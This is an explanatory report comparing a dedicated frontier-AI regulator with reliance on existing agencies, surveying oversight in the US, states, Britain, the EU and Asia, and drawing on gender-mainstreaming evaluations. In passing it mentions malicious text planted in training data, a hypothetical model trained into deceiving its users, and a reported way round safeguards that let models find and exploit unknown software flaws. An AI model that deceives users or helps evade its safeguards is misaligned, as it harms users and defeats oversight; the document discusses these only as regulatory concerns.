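# Should frontier AI safety have its own regulator or be left to existing agencies?

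## What is the choice between a dedicated AI regulator and existing agencies?

Governments can make a dedicated regulator responsible for the safety of the most capable AI models, or they can add this work to the agencies that already oversee medicine, finance, transport, consumer protection and security. A dedicated regulator, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has powers to make or enforce rules, and its main legal task is to oversee one hazard or technology. A sectoral regulator has powers over one field of activity, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has over medicines. Relying on sectoral regulators for AI safety is a form of mainstreaming, which means making a goal part of the ordinary work of every department or agency. Governments have mainstreamed gender equality and also the environment, where the practice is called environmental policy integration.

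Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few firms can make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An early definition, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), covered highly capable general models that might have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". That paper argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread.

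A further difficulty, which matters more for the choice of regulator, is that one frontier model has many uses. Unlike a medicine or an aircraft, the same model can advise a doctor, assess a loan application and write software for a power company. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats this range of purposes as what separates frontier AI from conventional tools. A fault in the model is therefore present wherever the model is used. If someone plants malicious text in the training data, every hospital, bank and ministry that uses the model may inherit the weakness on the same day. A medicines regulator deals with the model as a medical product and a bank supervisor deals with it as a lending tool, so neither has an obvious reason to examine the model itself or the company that trained it.

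### The jobs a safety regulator does

Regulation consists of several separate jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Regulatory bodies* lists the ones that radiation safety requires: making regulations and guides, authorising activities, reviewing and assessing them, inspecting, enforcing, and handling emergencies. Five jobs cover most of what people propose for frontier AI.

- Setting standards: deciding what developers must do and how much risk is too much.
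- Getting information and testing models: requiring reports, demanding documents, and examining models directly.
- Approving releases: making a regulator's consent a condition of putting a model on the market. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, regards control of this gate as critical to the FDA's effectiveness.
- Enforcing rules: imposing fines, ordering recalls or, in the FDA's case, debarring people and firms from the regulated business.
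- Responding to incidents: receiving reports when something goes wrong and acting on them quickly, if necessary by emergency order.

One body can do all five, but they can also be divided, as they are in accounting. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, recounts how this division developed in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Accounting bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001 reformers separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it, and in 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over its membership. That board writes the standards, auditors check companies' accounts against them, and securities regulators punish violations. Gadinis wants a similar division for AI.

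American AI policy already divides the work of regulation among different bodies, though with less planning. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a California law that sends incident reports to state officials and an Illinois law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The power to stop a release came from trade law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

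Splitting the jobs creates handovers that can fail. For example, a tester may find a serious danger but have no one to report it to who can act on it. The Commons committee found ten gaps in British AI safety law, and about half are missing jobs of this kind: no statutory access to models, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no required evidence before release, no compulsory incident reports, and no power to halt deployment.

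### The range of arrangements

Most proposals fall somewhere along a line that runs from leaving everything with today's agencies to building a new one outside them.

1. Sectoral regulators alone. Each agency applies its existing law to the AI it meets. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, has explained how its authority over unfair and deceptive practices reaches AI systems, and the FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices.

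2. Sectoral regulators with a coordinating office. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, considers a White House office for this purpose. Such an office would work from neutral ground among the agencies, but it could not regulate anyone directly and would depend on the agencies to act.

3. The same, with an evaluation body: a public institute that tests AI models but cannot compel or punish developers. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still sits in the Commerce Department, although Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that it now bears the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

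4. A regulator inside a ministry. New York's RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, set up an Office of AI Transparency within the state's Department of Financial Services, as Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) notes. A host department lends money, staff and legal powers. It also brings its own priorities.

5. A supervised self-regulatory organisation: a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart stress how much public law holds it up. FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees and approves its work.

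6. An independent agency. This is a dedicated regulator whose leaders the head of government cannot dismiss at will.

The arrangements are ordered by their distance from existing agencies, which does not determine how strong they are. A ministry office that could block releases would constrain developers far more than an independent commission that could only ask for reports. Governments could also combine arrangements. For example, an independent agency could supervise a self-regulatory organisation and get its test results from an evaluation body.

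In the United States, agencies' independence from the President is now in doubt. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an independent agency, while the Environmental Protection Agency began as an executive agency under the President. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 largely erased that difference. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could still create an independent AI commission. An American version of the sixth arrangement would probably be a separate agency with a specialist mission and much less protection from the President than its name suggests.

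### Regulating uses, models or developers

An AI law can apply based on what someone does with AI, what a model is like, or who built the model. That choice strongly affects which regulator makes sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the fullest argument for basing the law on who built the model, which they call entity-based regulation.

Their example of regulating uses is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking or healthcare, or to opportunities such as jobs. The bill also covered small decisions that feed into larger ones, so an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.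 A use-based law can therefore burden many people while missing the dangers particular to frontier AI. If training produces a model that deceives its users, the fault exists before anyone uses the model, and users are badly placed to find it. Lawmakers would also have to foresee which uses will be dangerous, while the number of uses keeps growing.

Regulating models puts the burden on far fewer people. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The operation count was a rough proxy for capability. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to work through a question. That count does not include the time spent answering. The smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at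 coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

Even counting the computing used in training is difficult. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted halfway. If a model keeps learning after release, all its later operation might count as training too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but different states would answer them differently, and companies would have reason to stay just under the threshold. They also don't think a law should use dangerous behaviour as the trigger, since a developer could then escape regulation by not looking for it.

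Some hazards do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might have one model that acts skilfully on its own but contains no dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker one that contains some, and the risk would come from combining them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that the law cover the company. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They illustrate the choice with drugs and banks. A pill that has already shipped does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, and American law regulates many financial firms as firms. A company-wide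 duty also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one, because the developer reports at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, whatever it calls the models. The duties could range from simple disclosure to the site licences and continuous inspection used in nuclear power. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour some form of transparency but take no position on how much further a law should go.

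Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections to their approach, the first more successfully than the second. The first is that developers might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. But banking and corporate law already have tests for common control, and with so few firms at the frontier, this would be easy to spot. The second, harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might not be adequate for this and that they have no very good answer. Spending is also a proxy, so a firm that found a much cheaper way to the frontier would escape a billion-dollar threshold until someone lowered it.

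The best arrangement depends partly on whether rules are triggered by uses, models or developers. Uses happen in hospitals, banks and workplaces, where sectoral regulators already have inspectors and legal powers. Rules about models need somebody who can measure models, which suggests at least an evaluation body. Rules about developers need a body that can examine a whole company, including its security and unreleased systems, and that is not a natural extension of regulating medicines or loans. These are only tendencies. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say which agency should administer their law, and New York assigned oversight of frontier developers to a financial department.

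### The case for each side

People were arguing for both options by May 2023. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the idea a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Within about a week, an opinion article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, argued in response that Congress should concentrate on "making every agency an AI agency".

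People who favour existing agencies argue that whoever judges harm from AI should know the industry in which it occurs. Harm in consumer finance means something quite different from harm in healthcare, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023). The same think tank points out that the United States never created a federal internet agency and let existing regulators adapt. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* grants that pooling technical knowledge may have some advantage, but sees little or none in pooling the policy knowledge needed to judge particular uses. It argues that an agency with authority over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and be a "shadow legislator". New regulatory processes also consume scarce resources and invite lawsuits, as a 2024 article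 from the Council on Foreign Relations observed.

This is also the official American position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also calls for national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, so it does not rely on sectoral expertise alone.

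Supporters of a dedicated regulator reply that the existing laws were written for other problems. The FTC's principal statute dates from 1914, and Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues that separate decisions by sectoral agencies do not amount to a national policy. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the accumulated result "regulatory debt", by analogy with the hasty fixes that make software harder to change, and want Congress to reduce it by creating a new expert agency. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators have some responsibility for AI but none coordinates them. The committee complained that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, while the law does not target "those who actually create and shape the systems", and it called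 for a new regulator. Sunstein argues that the United States already has specialist agencies for nuclear power, the environment and consumer finance, and that current risks and public concern justify one for AI.

The two sides sometimes have different agencies in mind. R Street objects to a body with power over all uses of AI. A regulator for only the few frontier AI companies would be much narrower and could leave hospitals and banks to their current regulators. But Ramzanali and Lenhart want their agency to handle competition and data protection too, which makes R Street's objection relevant again.

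### Dilution, capture and blind spots

The disagreement is largely about three ways a regulatory arrangement can fail, and each can be tested against evidence from older regulators.

Dilution occurs when a goal loses weight because an agency trades it off against its main mission. SCSP's memo raises the concern that an existing department's earlier responsibilities could constrain the outlook of an AI office placed inside it. A related failure is policy evaporation, in which a stated commitment shrinks at each step from policy to budget to practice. A new agency can also suffer dilution if its founding law gives it competing aims. For example, the agency Brookings proposed would both protect the public and promote AI innovation.

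Regulatory capture occurs when regulation steadily shifts towards the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public's. R Street argues that regulators of a single industry are at the highest risk of capture. The AI Now Institute is more sympathetic to FDA-style powers but shares the concern, citing a 2022 estimate that fees from applicant companies fund 65 percent of the FDA's work.

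A blind spot is a risk that no single agency has the duty, power and skill to notice and act on. AISI has the skill to test a frontier model but cannot require access to one before release, while a sectoral regulator may have strong powers over a product but lack the staff to examine the model inside it. SCSP expects a standalone agency to catch matters that slip through "jurisdictional cracks" between departments. In the same memo, SCSP warns that such an agency could move regulation away from the people who know each sector, and a body that understands models well may not recognise a dangerous dose or an unsound loan.

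## Who oversees frontier AI now?

At the end of 2026, no single body in the United States, Britain or the European Union did all five regulatory jobs for frontier AI. The EU came closest. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers, test their models, fine them and press them to withdraw a model, although developers do not need its consent to release one. In the United States and Britain, the specialist testing bodies cannot compel anyone to hand over a model. The agencies with compulsory powers have them for other purposes, such as controlling exports, preventing consumer deception and protecting personal data.

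### The American review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main federal arrangement for examining frontier models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), assigns most of the work to security agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the review in consultation with several other offices.

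The review starts with classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Early access is meant to help critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, again voluntary for companies, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

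Developers can decline at every step. The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped that draft in May after weeks of internal conflict.

The review is also narrow, because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. The review would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

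The NSA director has a great deal of discretion within that narrow field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The order gives no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a utility that does not get early access cannot tell why. The Federation proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

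The details are in a framework that the administration finished but did not publish. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but did not describe its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. By 10 September, when CBS News covered the subject again, the framework was still unpublished and a coalition from left and right was calling for its release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

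The framework was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that outsiders could not determine, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no formal obligations on developers in the order, but asked whether the government might use the early-access timetable to impose "soft mandates".

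The order does not name CAISI, the civilian office that tests models. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI. The office began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in June 2025. It gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It can examine some other models without the developer's permission, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. But if CAISI found a serious danger in an unreleased model, it would have no power of its own to delay the release.

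### The export-control action against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model by other means. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The method could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

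Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so the export rule led it to disable the models for everyone, in effect a worldwide recall.

The government then relaxed the restriction in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 and allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to work with it, but did not exempt Fable 5. Fortune (2026) described intensive talks in the two weeks between the letters. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the official reason was a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

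The legal basis for all this was uncertain. Commerce relied on a 2018 statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown considers several parts of the action new:

- Commerce appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule had covered only model weights, the numbers that training produces, and the administration had chosen not to enforce it.
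- The letter treated access over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software, and a bill pending in Congress would give it this very power.
- The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreigners of every nationality.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. The government withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

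The episode is good evidence that the United States can quickly remove a frontier model from the market without a dedicated regulator, but much weaker evidence that existing powers are adequate for safety. Export law addresses the risk that a foreigner might obtain something, so it offers little help with a model that malfunctions in an American hospital. Commerce also did not publish a test that other developers could apply to their own models in advance. On the day of the second letter, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. That company had received no public order, which suggests that the voluntary review had already become harder to refuse.

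### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, the White House added a committee and a voluntary accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. The companies' commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". A separate order that day replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). This change explains the names of the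 newest American bodies.

One of these is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The task force is a version of the coordinating office described earlier, with existing agency heads as its members.

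Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk that covers "model control and accountability", biological dangers, other uses of AI that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and attacks on computer systems and essential infrastructure. The report could go well beyond the cyber risks that the June order covers. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

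The task force has also begun to take on incident response. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). That same week, the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". It is unclear what they could do to a company that ignored them. Trump did not specify the task force's powers when he announced it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

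Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion, and compares it to the way financial firms developed risk models with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But those regulators can examine firms and punish them under statutes passed by Congress, whereas the task force would have to borrow such powers from its members. Trump also gave the task force two competing aims, to keep the United States in the lead and to protect American lives, and Clayton has argued that "the risk of not being first is high".

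### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has the clearest compulsory powers of the agencies represented on the task force. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

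The FTC is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer tells customers that its model has a safeguard that does not exist, the FTC can treat this as deception even without an AI law. It can also impose severe remedies. In a 2021 settlement, it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Anthropic has acknowledged that the current investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

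Consumer law has limits as a safety regime. The FTC mostly acts after a product has reached the public, and it does not approve models before release. A deception case requires a misleading claim, so it would be harder to bring against a developer that promised little. If nobody had misdescribed a dangerous model, the FTC would need to show unfairness, which its governing statute defines as a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This test is poorly suited to a secret model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories.

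### State laws

Three states have passed laws specifically on frontier developers. The June executive order left those laws in place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the order does not mention overriding state AI laws, although doing so had been a priority for the administration six months earlier.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's Attorney General can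 seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but registration for large developers was already open in late 2026. An office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The department supervises banks and insurers, which makes it an odd place for frontier AI oversight, but it has long experience of examining large companies.

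Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Private auditors will do this work, which neither California nor New York has assigned to anyone outside the developer.

These laws make developers disclose what they are doing and, in Illinois, pay someone to check it. They do not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The penalties are also small for the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Publicity and the risk of later lawsuits may matter more to these companies than the fines.

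### Britain

Britain chose early and openly to rely on existing agencies. In March 2023, the government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* rejected a new AI regulator and asked existing ones to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no statutory force. The government considered legally requiring regulators to have regard to them, but wanted to try the voluntary version first. In February 2024, it asked a number of regulators to publish their plans and offered £10 million to build their expertise.

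Regulators' powers still come from their own statutes. For example, in October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The regulator was concerned that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users, especially children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The regulator's use of compulsory power changed what Snap did, but the case concerned Snap's handling of personal data and gave the regulator no reason to examine what else OpenAI's model could do.

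Successive governments accepted that the most powerful models might need more than this. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop these models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The government did not create the promised powers, and their absence accounts for several of the gaps that the Commons committee listed in 2026.

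AISI therefore relies on developers' cooperation. The government created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the science and technology department, and renamed it in February 2025. Developers give it early access to some models, and it reports weaknesses for them to fix. This has let British officials study systems that no existing regulator would have examined, but a company can still withhold a model or limit what the testers see. The US government could restrict access too, because most of the leading developers are American. Conner's unanswered question about sharing models with foreign governments is therefore important to the British government.

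Australia has moved towards the British model. Its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, then decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws and regulators and to set up an AI safety institute.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns oversight of AI models and their uses to different regulators. The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its specialist AI Office. National authorities supervise AI systems in use. For products that already have a safety regulator, such as medical devices or machinery, that regulator normally oversees the AI in them too, and financial supervisors oversee banks' use of high-risk AI.

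The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Developers who reject the code, as Meta did, must comply in some other way.

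The AI Office could not punish anybody for breaking these rules during their first year, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now require documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model's ordinary interface or its source code. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which gives it grounds to investigate.

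As a final step, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer who refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest technology companies, the maximum would run to billions, far more than the Californian penalty. This is close to a power to stop a release, but it applies after a model is on the market. The Commission does not have to approve a model first, so detecting a danger before release still depends largely on the developer's own tests.

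The line between models and uses causes some difficulty because the same company often supplies both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and the models behind it. The original Act gave the AI Office power to supervise such combined systems. The Act also lets a national authority that cannot get information about a model ask the AI Office to obtain it. American and British arrangements mostly lack formal handovers of this kind.

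The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, centralises more of this work. The Commission wanted the AI Office to have sole charge of systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It also proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The proposal did not delay the new powers over general-purpose models, so the specialist half of the European system would start operating well before the sectoral half.

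Older laws still matter in the meantime. In March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. Like the American export controls, the order was a fast and effective intervention by an agency with another mission. The remedies concerned privacy notices, users' rights and age checks because those were the areas the agency could regulate.

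### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea regulates frontier AI through its Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the AI Basic Act. The act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry. Officials can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. But the fines reach only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. The ministry also promotes the Korean AI industry. A separate safety institute, within a government-funded research institute, tests models.

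Japan relies even less on compulsion. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 created a headquarters under the Prime Minister, where all the ministries plan AI policy together. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, develops testing methods but does not regulate. Anyone who wants to force a Japanese developer to change a product has to use another law, such as privacy or copyright law.

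China regulates generative AI through an existing agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet. The agency led the drafting of rules that took effect in August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment and register before launching public services that could influence opinion. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for these assessments, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. A government can therefore require approval before release without creating a new agency, but an existing agency's main mission can strongly shape what it assesses. The Chinese standard deals far more with what a chatbot might write than with whether a model could escape its developer's control.

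### Who tests, who can compel and who can stop a release

| Jurisdiction | Who tests models | Who can compel developers | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | NSA and CAISI, with developers' consent | FTC, for documents and testimony; Commerce, through export licences | Commerce, on contested legal grounds |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developers; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | State authorities, for safety frameworks and incident reports | No office with a power of prior approval |
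| Britain | AISI, with developers' consent | Existing regulators, within their own fields | No body for the model itself; regulators can act against some uses |
| European Union | Developers; AI Office and its appointed experts | AI Office for models; national authorities for uses | Commission can seek withdrawal, backed by fines, after release |
| South Korea | Developers; a safety institute | Science ministry, with small fines | Science ministry can order a company to stop a violation |
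| Japan | Developers; a safety institute | Existing regulators, within their own fields | No dedicated power |
| China | Companies, under the internet regulator's review | Internet regulator | Internet regulator, before launch of public services |

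## What happened when gender equality became every department's job?

Nearly every large aid agency made gender equality part of every department's work after a United Nations conference in Beijing in 1995. Many later hired evaluators to assess this approach, known as gender mainstreaming, so it has a much longer record than Britain's reliance on existing regulators for AI. The results were mostly poor. Agencies wrote policies and manuals, trained some staff and then turned to other priorities. They did better where gender equality helped a department with its existing mission, or where specialists worked on a project from the start.

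### What mainstreaming replaced

The term "mainstreaming" comes from education, where it means teaching children with disabilities in ordinary classes. *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011) traces how aid agencies came to adopt it. In the early 1970s, agencies began to follow an approach called "women in development", which treated women as a neglected economic resource and tried to include them in projects, often through small loans, education or training. The World Bank and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up specialist offices for this work.

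These offices were weak. USAID's had a programme budget of $1 million a year or less for most of its early years. It could urge the rest of the agency to act, but it could not offer project money or technical help. It also depended on reports from reluctant field offices, where "paper compliance is a developed art", according to a 1981 study by Kathleen Staudt. Many projects for women ended up as small additions to larger projects that otherwise stayed the same.

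By the mid-1980s, critics wanted agencies to look at the unequal power of men and women, instead of only adding women to existing projects. A UN conference in Nairobi in 1985 first applied mainstreaming to this problem, and the Beijing conference made it the main strategy. In 1997, the UN's Economic and Social Council defined gender mainstreaming as assessing what any planned action would mean for women and men, "in all areas and at all levels". It also said that mainstreaming did not replace programmes for women or specialist gender units.

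A hypothetical road project illustrates how this should work. The agency's policy requires staff to consider gender in every project, so they first study how men and women travel in the area. They find that women mostly walk to market along paths that the new road would cut. They then write an action plan with tasks, such as building crossings and hiring women for some of the construction jobs, and make a named person responsible for each. The agency gives the engineers training and a budget for the extra work, then monitors whether women get the jobs and use the crossings. A gender specialist advises the engineers, who do most of the work.

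### The African Development Bank's review

Risby, an evaluator at the African Development Bank, and Todd, a consultant, collected about 100 evaluations to learn how often this had happened. They kept the 26 that dealt specifically with gender or women across an agency or a group of countries, and left out academic studies, evaluations of single projects and managers' reviews of their own work. Their review covers 1990 to 2010 and includes national aid agencies, UN bodies and development banks, but not the African Development Bank, which had never evaluated its own work on gender.

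Risby and Todd then listed what mainstreaming would need to succeed: committed leaders, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and a system of incentives and accountability. They coded each evaluation for evidence on these points. They had also hoped to report how much mainstreaming had improved people's lives, but most agencies' records were so poor that Risby and Todd had to concentrate on what happened inside the agencies.

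The review is good evidence that agencies failed to carry out their policies. It is weaker evidence that they should have taken a different approach, because it does not compare agencies that mainstreamed gender with similar ones that left it to specialists. Some agencies also appear more than once (the World Bank three times), and Risby and Todd did not formally grade the quality of the evaluations.

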